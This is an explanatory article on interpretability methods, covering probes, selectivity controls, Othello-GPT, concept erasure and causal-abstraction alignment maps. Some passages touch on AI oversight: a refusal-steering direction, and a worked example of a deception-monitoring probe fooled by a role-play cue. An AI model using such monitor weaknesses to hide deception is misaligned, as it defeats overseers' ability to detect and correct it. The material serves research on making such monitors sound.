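# Choosing and validating analysis methods in mechanistic interpretability

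## What kinds of analysis method are there, and what makes one verifiable?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it computes its outputs. Engineers design a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody specifies what those weights do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

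Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, propose a role for each part and test the proposal. In concept-based work, they start from a concept, such as deception, and look for whatever corresponds to it inside the network. Both approaches require turning a long list of numbers into a statement a person can understand. Methods for doing this differ greatly in how much the resulting statements can express and how easily anyone can check them.

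### Activations, directions and superposition

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It updates that list layer by layer, and the final version determines the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. A list of $d$ numbers is also a point in $d$-dimensional space, which is why researchers describe networks in geometric terms.

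The layers do not overwrite the list. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so that after layer $\ell$ the activation is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting list for the token, attention blocks ($\text{Attn}$) bring in information from other tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons ($\text{MLP}$) transform what is already there. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every layer reads from it and writes to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

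The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because an engineer could rotate the whole space, rotate every weight matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. It therefore usually makes more sense to ask what a direction (a weighted combination of all the coordinates) means than to ask what the 412th coordinate means.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts as such directions, or as small linear subspaces. If the direction $\phi$ represents a concept, the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should strengthen it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which linear representation is the best description of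 every concept, from a weak version that covers only some. They treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

There may also be more concepts than dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this to store many features (internal structures that correspond to concepts) in overlapping directions, which causes some interference. Elhage and colleagues point out that many neurons share the residual stream. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, though other explanations exist and researchers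 still dispute how much they can learn from single neurons.

### Four families of method

Some methods read a model's activations without changing them. A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a labelled property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the coordinates, while a nonlinear probe adds hidden layers. The model uses a matrix to convert its last activation into token scores. The logit lens applies that matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, which gives the tokens the model would score highest if it stopped there. The tuned lens applies a learned correction first, because earlier layers may arrange information differently from the last one.

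Other methods intervene on the model as it runs. In activation patching, researchers replace an activation with one from another input and measure how the output changes. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. In steering, they add a vector to the activations to try to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way.

A third family decomposes activations into parts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. It doesn't specify which concepts the directions should represent, so a person or a language model has to label each one afterwards, usually by examining the texts on which it is most active. A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation by learning to reproduce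 an MLP block's output from the block's input using a few active features.

The newest family of methods describes activations in words. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a second prompt and lets the language model continue the text. LatentQA fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one language model to turn an activation into free text and another to try to rebuild the activation from that text.

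### A single direction, worked by hand

One of the simplest methods needs nothing but averages. Researchers collect activations from inputs that have a property and from inputs that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{present}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{absent}).$$

A difference-in-means vector can be used for both detection and steering. Barez and colleagues cite the example of Arditi and colleagues (2024), who subtracted the average activation on prompts that a model should answer from the average on prompts that it refuses. They found that intervening along the resulting direction could strongly change refusal behaviour.

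Suppose a network's activations have only two coordinates. Three texts with a positive tone produce (3,1), (4,2) and (5,0). Three with a negative tone produce (1,1), (0,2) and (2,0). The group means are (4,1) and (1,1), and subtracting the second from the first gives $v = (3,0)$.

We classify an activation by multiplying it by $v$ coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The positive texts score 9, 12 and 15, and the negative ones score 3, 0 and 6. The point halfway between the two means, (2.5, 1), scores 7.5, and a cut-off at that score classifies all six texts correctly.

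Steering adds $v$ to each negative activation. This moves (1,1) to (4,1), which is the positive mean, (0,2) to (3,2), and (2,0) to (5,0), so all three now lie on the positive side. The strength of steering matters because adding only half of $v$ moves (0,2) to (1.5, 2), which scores 4.5 and stays on the negative side.

Since the second coordinate of $v$ is zero, (3,1) and (3,100) get the same score, so the score doesn't reflect anything the network stores along that axis. The method also fails completely on some patterns. If the positive activations are (0,0) and (2,2) and the negative ones are (0,2) and (2,0), both groups have the mean (1,1), so the difference between the means is (0,0), which gives no direction. A text is positive here when its two coordinates are equal, which is a simple rule. A linear probe can't learn it because no straight line separates the groups, but a small nonlinear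 classifier could.

### Decodable, used, and the algorithm itself

This arithmetic does not depend on what the network does next. If the later layers respond only to the second coordinate, the classifier is still perfect on the six original activations, but steering along (3,0) has no effect. In that case, tone can be decoded from the activations even though the network does not use it there.

Now suppose that steering does work, and adding $v$ flips the network's answer on all three negative texts. Correct classification and successful steering still don't establish which algorithm the network runs, because at least two fit. The network might answer "positive" whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2.5, or whenever the two coordinates sum to more than 3. Both rules classify the six texts correctly and give the observed result after steering. Adding (0,2) to the negative activation (1,1) would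 distinguish them, because the result, (1,3), is negative under the first rule and positive under the second.

In real networks, probing a layer can miss information the model uses there and find information it doesn't. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that cover the objects flips predictions, even though probes recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from these tokens, but patching them no longer changes the prediction, so a team using only probes would have looked in the wrong layer.

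Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, formalise such distinctions using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there. If changing the activations changes refusal, the researcher may say that intervening there works under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the finding will hold up against new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). On their account, a steering vector is a means of controlling the network's behaviour. It may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and it may push the network along a route its ordinary computation never takes.

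*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a finer scale and treats whether a method has recovered the right direction as a separate question. A feature's values can be decodable even when the data don't determine its direction.

Claims about an algorithm need experiments for which rival accounts predict different results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes a model example from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neural activity in both hemispheres of a motor area predicts that movement. Each hemisphere might sustain this activity alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or they might depend on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity pattern was disturbed but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the waiting period.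 This suggested that the hemispheres are partly redundant modules, each able to maintain the movement plan and restore the other.

Researchers often word their published claims more strongly than such evidence supports. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had language models compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. The main annotator, Claude Opus 4.5, labeled about 53% of the claims as open to a stronger reading than the method supports. A typical example is a probing result that a paper reports with the verb "encodes". The exact share is unreliable, since the same model flagged only 42% when it repeated the task through an automated pipeline with a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues stress that overly strong wording does not make the underlying finding wrong.

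### What flexibility buys and what it costs

Three terms help in comparing the methods. Expressiveness is the range of structures or statements that a method can output. Difference-in-means can output one direction, while an NLA can output any sentence. Verifiability is how easily someone can check a method's claim against evidence that the method did not produce. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, as opposed to how plausible it seems to a reader.

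Verifiability and faithfulness are separate properties. The claim that the toy network uses only its first coordinate is very easy to check, but it is false if the network uses the sum. A fluent description of an activation could be entirely right even if nobody can confirm it.

The methods also differ in how much evidence their built-in scores provide. A linear probe predicts labels for new inputs whose labels are known, and its direction also predicts the effect of steering. An SAE's reconstruction error measures how well its dictionary rebuilds the activations, but as Joshi and colleagues note, many different dictionaries can do this about equally well. An NLA's score measures how well its own second model rebuilds the activation from the text, so a high score does not confirm each sentence. A researcher who wants to rely on one sentence has to derive a prediction from it and test that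 separately.

The central trade-off is that a more flexible method can find more structure, but some of that structure may come from the method itself. The six activations in the worked example can be labelled "positive" or "negative" in 64 ways. A straight line can produce only 28 of these labellings, so fitting the labels with a line is a real but modest test. A classifier flexible enough to memorise six points can produce all 64, so we would learn nothing about the network from its success on those points. Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about complex probes, which may compute a property from the activations even when the network has not encoded it in any meaningful sense.

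The same problem arises whenever a method is more flexible than it needs to be. Some researchers test a proposed algorithm with an alignment map, a function that translates a network's activations into the algorithm's variables. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that if the map is expressive enough, a hypothesis can score highly even when the network does not implement it. A 2026 forum post, *interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable*, raises a similar concern about NLAs, because the model that writes the explanation is powerful enough to add information that the activation never contained. The post recommends trying simple methods first and trusting a method roughly in inverse proportion to its complexity.

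A reader of the post objected that complexity is a property of the tool, while falsifiability is a property of the claim. This reader had directly inspected the weights of a small transformer's attention mechanism, which is one of the simplest methods, and concluded that the model had learned the grammar of quotation marks and that of brackets. A few test sentences refuted both conclusions. The model attended to the latest bracket regardless of nesting.

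The objection seems right but incomplete, and the post concedes that validation matters most. People trust AlphaFold, a very complex system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because researchers have checked its predictions against known structures. For a question such as whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, researchers have no known answers to check against, so the post uses complexity as a rough proxy for how much to distrust a method.

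## Why do researchers prefer linear probes to more powerful ones?

Researchers usually prefer linear probes because a probe with hidden layers can compute a property itself, so its success may be due more to the probe than to the network. This is a good reason, but linear probes can also mislead by memorising labels or picking up accidental cues.

### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the network on labelled inputs, record the activations at one layer, and leave the network's own weights alone. For a yes-or-no property, the standard linear probe is logistic regression, which turns an activation $h$ into a probability:

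$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}.$$

Here $w$ holds one weight per coordinate and $b$ shifts the cut-off. Training adjusts both to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ when the true label is "yes" and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is "no". If $w$ and $b$ start at zero, the probe gives $p = 0.5$ for (3,1), one of the positive texts from the earlier toy example. One step of gradient descent on this text then adds $0.5 \times (3,1)$, times a small step size, to $w$, which raises its $p$.

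A multilayer probe, or MLP probe, adds hidden units between the input $h$ and the output. With one hidden layer, its output is $\text{softmax}(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 h))$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and softmax converts scores into probabilities for each class. It is trained the same way as a linear probe.

Researchers test a probe on inputs it has not seen and compare its accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. A stricter comparison is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, since even an untrained network preserves a lot of information about its input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first contextual layer. When they passed ELMo's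 word vectors through an untrained network instead, a linear probe still reached 96.3%.

### What a hidden layer can add

Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 2 for French text and 0 for English, and its second is 2 for questions and 0 for statements. A researcher labels English statements and French questions "yes" and everything else "no". The "yes" activations are (0,0) and (2,2), and the "no" activations are (0,2) and (2,0), the same four points that a straight line couldn't separate earlier. This pattern is called XOR, and a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right.

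An MLP probe needs only two hidden units, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Their sum is 0 for every "yes" and 2 for every "no", so a cut-off at 1 gives perfect accuracy. The probe would be just as accurate even if the network used the language to choose its vocabulary and the question mark to decide whether to answer, and never combined the two.

Linear probes are also closer to what the network itself can do. Each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its input, so it can read in one step whatever a linear probe can. Even so, a linear probe can find a property the network never computes, because the probe still does some computation of its own, though less than a more powerful probe could. For example, a linear probe would read "French, or a question, or both" perfectly from the same activations, because this property is true whenever $x_1 + x_2$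 exceeds 1.

### Random labels as a control

To measure a probe's contribution, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They assigned each distinct word a random but fixed part of speech, so "run" might always count as an adverb. The network can't have learned these random assignments from language, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

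| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but more than 21 points higher on the random one. With 1,024 input coordinates and 45 tags, the MLP has over a million weights, against about 46,000 for the linear probe. The linear probe still memorises a lot, reaching 71.2% accuracy on random labels. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer reliably improved selectivity, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not.

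Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identities are easier to read there, not because that layer represents grammar better.

On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the MLP was more accurate than a bilinear probe (the closest equivalent of a linear one), at 92.3% versus 89.0%. The MLP's selectivity was slightly negative, at −0.7, but Hewitt and Liang still concluded that the simpler probe may be unable to find some information about sentence structure.

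### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. If the aim is to find out how much information an activation $R$ carries about a label $T$, then the quantity to estimate is their mutual information, the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

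The information that activations $R$ carry about a label $T$ can be estimated as $H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$, where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss on new examples. A probe can only underestimate the information, so the one with the lowest loss gives the best estimate, however complex it is. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty is estimated at 3.61 bits per word. The best probe tested on BERT, a language model from Google, had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations carry at least about 3.38 bits. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would give an estimate of 3.11 bits for the same activations.

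They also object to penalising memorisation. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that memorise badly, even though knowing a language requires much memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) later found another problem with selectivity. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but a separate test in the same paper suggested the opposite. These results cast doubt on the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe.

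The most accurate probe is the right choice for measuring how much information a model's activations contain, but that measurement isn't useful for studying the model. Pimentel and colleagues show that if BERT gives every sentence different activations, as it almost certainly does, those activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about English but nothing about BERT. They acknowledge this and suggest studying how easily a probe can extract the information, which is largely what supporters of simple probes already wanted to measure.

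Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction in bits. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In their online version, she sends the first batch without using a probe. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They repeat this with larger and larger batches. If the probe gives a label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits.

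With eight yes-or-no labels, for instance, the first two take one bit each. If the probe has then found a clear pattern and gives each remaining label a probability of 0.9, the other six take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of 2.9. If the labels are random and the probe can do no better than 0.5, the total is 8. A probe that learns from few examples therefore scores better. A second version counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, so smaller probes score better, and the results of the two versions largely agreed.

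On ELMo's word-vector layer, Voita and Titov's MLP probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, at 96.3% against 93.7%. Description length was greater for the random tags, as it should be, at 267 kilobits against 163. When they repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of them, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

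This compromise allows powerful probes but penalizes their power. It does not solve the XOR problem, because the rule that combines language and question marks is so simple that a small probe could learn it from a handful of examples. The resulting short code would not show that the network itself combines them.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

Something very similar happened with Othello, a board game in which two players, black and white, take turns placing discs and flip the opponent's discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games written as lists of moves. The model never saw a board, but it learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

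Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 tiles as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20.4%, not much better than their 26.7% on a randomly initialised network. MLP probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the random network, so they were not simply computing the board from the moves. Editing the activations until the MLP probe's output matched a different board also changed the model's predictions to fit that board. These results suggested that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form.

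Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, was suspicious of the more powerful probes. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes finding a neuron that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse on even moves. The model was tracking whether the disc on a tile belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the tiles as "mine", "yours" and "empty". Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the best linear probe on the old colour labels and 98.7% for the best MLP.

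The old labels failed because colour is an XOR of whether the disc belongs to the player to move and which player that is. If one direction has the value +1 for discs belonging to the player to move and −1 for the opponent's, a black disc gives +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and a white disc gives the reverse. When both situations are equally common, black and white discs both average zero along this direction, so a linear probe can't use it to distinguish colour. Nanda suspects that the MLP probe read both pieces of information and combined them.

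The new directions also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activations to turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 with the earlier gradient-based edits and 2.72 with no intervention. Later work supports the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found linear probe accuracies from 90.8% to 99.5% with the same relabelling. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision.

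When a linear probe fails, the problem may be the researcher's labels rather than the network's representation. In Othello, black and white are the obvious labels for a human, but "mine" and "yours" are more useful for a model that has to predict both players' moves, because the same rules then apply on every turn. Going straight to an MLP probe hides the mistake, because the probe can convert between the two sets of labels. A linear probe's failure at least gives the researcher a reason to look for better labels.

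Better labels may not exist, and whether a representation counts as linear depends partly on how we describe the feature. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

### Cues that happen to match the label

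The Othello model also shows how a probe can fail when the data change. Nanda found that a linear probe for disc colour is nearly perfect if researchers train and test it only on odd moves, when black is always to play. It transfers reasonably well to even moves, but only if they flip its output. Otherwise, it would label most black discs white and vice versa. Testing on new games would not reveal this problem if the tests included only odd moves.

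A probe for deception could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 when a model is being deceptive, the second is 4 when its prompt asks for role-play, and each is 0 otherwise. If every deceptive example in the training set involves role-play and no honest one does, the two groups sit at (1,4) and (0,0). The difference-in-means direction is (1,4), which gives them scores of 17 and 0, with a cut-off of 8.5. Deception without role-play, at (1,0), scores only 1 and is classified as honest, while honest role-play, at (0,4), scores 16 and is classified as deceptive. The probe is linear and perfectly accurate on new examples from the same source, but it mostly detects role-play. Companies that use probes to monitor deployed models and researchers who train probes on sparse autoencoder features both face this risk.

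Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That inference seems too strong if the control uses random labels, because a probe that relies on role-play would do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, and so look highly selective. Researchers need a control that targets the particular cue they are worried about.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.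 All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control. The average margin in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.284 for probes on a LLaMA model and 0.263 for those on a Qwen model. Position therefore cannot explain the result, though another cue that was not controlled for still could.

### Erasing a concept to see whether the network needs it

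Even a probe that detects the right property on every kind of data shows only a correlation, because the later layers may not use that property, as in the toy network. One way to test whether the network depends on the property is to remove it from the activations and see whether the output changes.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from its activations, then deleted the directions the classifier used. They repeated this on what remained until no linear classifier could do appreciably better than guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

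Linear probes could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Yet removing this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Probes identified coarse parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletions cut it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property. Six is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a probe can accurately read information that the model's later computation hardly depends on.

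Repeated deletion is a blunt tool, though. For fine-grained parts of speech, it removed 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random was enough to bring word prediction down to 56.5%. *LEACE* (2023) gives a more precise method, based on a theorem: no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, if and only if every class has the same average activation. To erase a concept from linear probes, it is therefore enough to make the averages equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible change to the activations:

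$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mathbb{E}[x]).$$

$W$ rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

In the toy example of positive and negative texts, the two averages differ only in the first coordinate. LEACE replaces that coordinate with an estimate based on the second, which it leaves unchanged. The positive texts (3,1), (4,2) and (5,0) become (2.5,1), (1.75,2) and (3.25,0). The negative texts (1,1), (0,2) and (2,0) become the same three points, so the two groups can no longer be told apart.

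The *LEACE* paper erased linearly readable information about parts of speech at every layer of several language models. For LLaMA 7B, this raised the loss in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model relies on that information. However, the size of the effect depends on the erasure method, since a cruder one raised the loss to 3.24. The method also affects which layer seems to matter most. In a repeat of the BERT experiment, the older method had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

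Equal averages do not guarantee that a concept is gone. In the XOR example, both groups already have the average (1,1), so LEACE would change nothing and an MLP probe would still be perfect. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that some linear scores can leak information too. If one group scores 1, 1 and −2 and the other scores 0, 0 and 0, both average zero, but the member of the first group scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs.

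Many researchers use a quicker test and delete only the single direction that their probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this proves very little. Suppose a network stores the same value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs $y$, because the deletion did not remove $y$ from the network.

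Jiang tested this on small models that track variables such as how deeply brackets are nested. In every case checked, a new probe recovered essentially all of the original accuracy after the deletion. In one transformer, the deletion removed nearly a third of the model's accuracy on the task, while the new probe still scored 100%. In a pretrained Mamba model (an alternative to the transformer), deleting one direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, which would normally suggest that the model wasn't using the representation. But deleting directions until no linear probe could decode the variable removed almost all of the model's accuracy.

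In Jiang's main comparison, the two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy after the fuller deletion, but less than 3% after random deletions of the same size. In all the pretrained models, the variable was also easiest to read several layers after the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage, a difference that a layer-by-layer chart of probe accuracy tends to obscure.

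## Can any network be made to match any algorithm?

Erasing a variable can show that a network needs it, but not how the network combines it with other variables. Researchers test claims about a whole algorithm using causal abstraction, which compares interventions on the network with the same interventions on the algorithm. The comparison depends on the alignment map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables.

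If the map between a network and an algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, almost any network that solves a task will match almost any algorithm for that task, so a match is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps. This is sensible, but it assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly.

### Swapping one variable at a time

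A standard example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. A natural algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the results.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small hand-built network for this task. Suppose each object is 0 or 1. The first layer has four neurons:

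$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).$$

The sum $L = h_1 + h_2$ is 0 if the left pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and $R = h_3 + h_4$ does the same for the right pair. The remaining layers compute

$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(|L - R| - 0.99\,(L + R)\big),$$

and the network answers "yes" when $y = 0$. The proposed alignment map assigns $h_1$ and $h_2$ to the variable "left pair matches", and $h_3$ and $h_4$ to "right pair matches".

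An interchange intervention tests this map. We choose a base input and a source input, then copy one variable's value from the source run into the base run, in both the algorithm and the network. This is activation patching, with the algorithm predicting what the patched network will output. For example, in the base (1,1,0,1), only the left pair matches, so the answer is "no". In the source (1,0,0,0), the left pair doesn't match. Copying that value into the algorithm's base run leaves two mismatched pairs, so the answer should change to "yes". In the network, we replace $(h_1, h_2) = (0,0)$ with $(1,0)$. Now $L$ and $R$ are both 1 and $y$ is 0, so the network also answers "yes".

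Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. With 16 possible inputs there are 256 combinations of base and source, and this network gets all of them right. If we had assigned "left pair matches" to $h_1$ alone, the swap would leave out any mismatch recorded in $h_2$, and the score would fall to 176 out of 256, or 69%. Guessing would give about 50%, so a wrong map can do noticeably better than chance.

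### Learning a linear map

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Suppose two neurons store $a = L + R$ and $b = L - R$. The base input has $L = 0$ and $R = 1$, so $(a, b) = (1, -1)$. The source input has $L = 1$ and $R = 0$, so $(a, b) = (1, 1)$. Copying only $L$ from the source into the base should produce $L = R = 1$, or $(a, b) = (2, 0)$. But copying $a$ changes nothing, and copying $b$ produces $(1, 1)$, which changes $R$ as well as $L$.

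Rotating the coordinates solves this. The combination $u = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ depends only on $L$, and $v = (a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ depends only on $R$. If we copy $u$ from the source, keep $v$ from the base and rotate back, we get exactly (2,0).

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from examples. It leaves the network's weights alone and trains an orthogonal matrix $Q$, whose first $k$ rotated coordinates stand for the algorithm's variable. Each swap produces a new activation:

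$$h' = Q \begin{bmatrix} (Q^\top h_{\text{source}})_{1 \ldots k} \\ (Q^\top h_{\text{base}})_{k+1 \ldots n} \end{bmatrix}.$$

The network continues from $h'$, and gradient descent adjusts $Q$ to reduce $-\log p(y^* \mid h')$, where $y^*$ is the algorithm's answer after the same swap. To save computation, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, learns only the $k$ directions needed for the swap instead of the whole matrix. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns how many dimensions to swap, which researchers previously had to find by trial and error.

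The original DAS paper, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), tested the method on networks trained on hierarchical equality. For the algorithm that checks both pairs, DAS found perfect or nearly perfect alignments in several settings. The best alignment from a brute-force search scored 0.60, and the best one that gave each variable its own neurons scored 0.73. The researchers also looked for the identity of the first object inside the subspace for left equality and largely failed to find it, which suggests that the network stored the relation between the objects and not just the objects themselves.

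### A map that does the work itself

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. Another circuit from Geiger and colleagues, which stores two bits, shows what a nonlinear map can do. The first bit, $d_1$, is 1 if the left pair matches. The second, $d_2$, is the final answer, which the circuit computes in one step from all four inputs. The output copies $d_2$, and nothing reads $d_1$.

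We can still align this circuit with the algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. Let "left pair matches" be $d_1$, and let "right pair matches" be true whenever $d_1$ and $d_2$ agree. Both variables then have the correct value on every input. Suppose both pairs match in the base input, so the bits are (1,1), and we copy in "left pair doesn't match" from another input. This sets $d_1$ to 0. "Right pair matches" must stay true, so $d_2$ must also become 0. The circuit then outputs "no", as the algorithm would.

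Every other swap works too, so the score is 100%, even though the output never depended on $d_1$. The swap worked because translating back into the circuit's own bits rewrote the final answer, so the map made the comparison that the circuit was supposed to make. No rotation of the two bits could do this, because "agree" is the XOR pattern with the labels reversed.

### Why an unrestricted map always exists

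Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this trick works in general. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer (input-injectivity).
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, some activation makes the network choose that answer without a tie (strict output-surjectivity).
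4. The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, a perfect alignment map exists between the network and any algorithm that solves the task.

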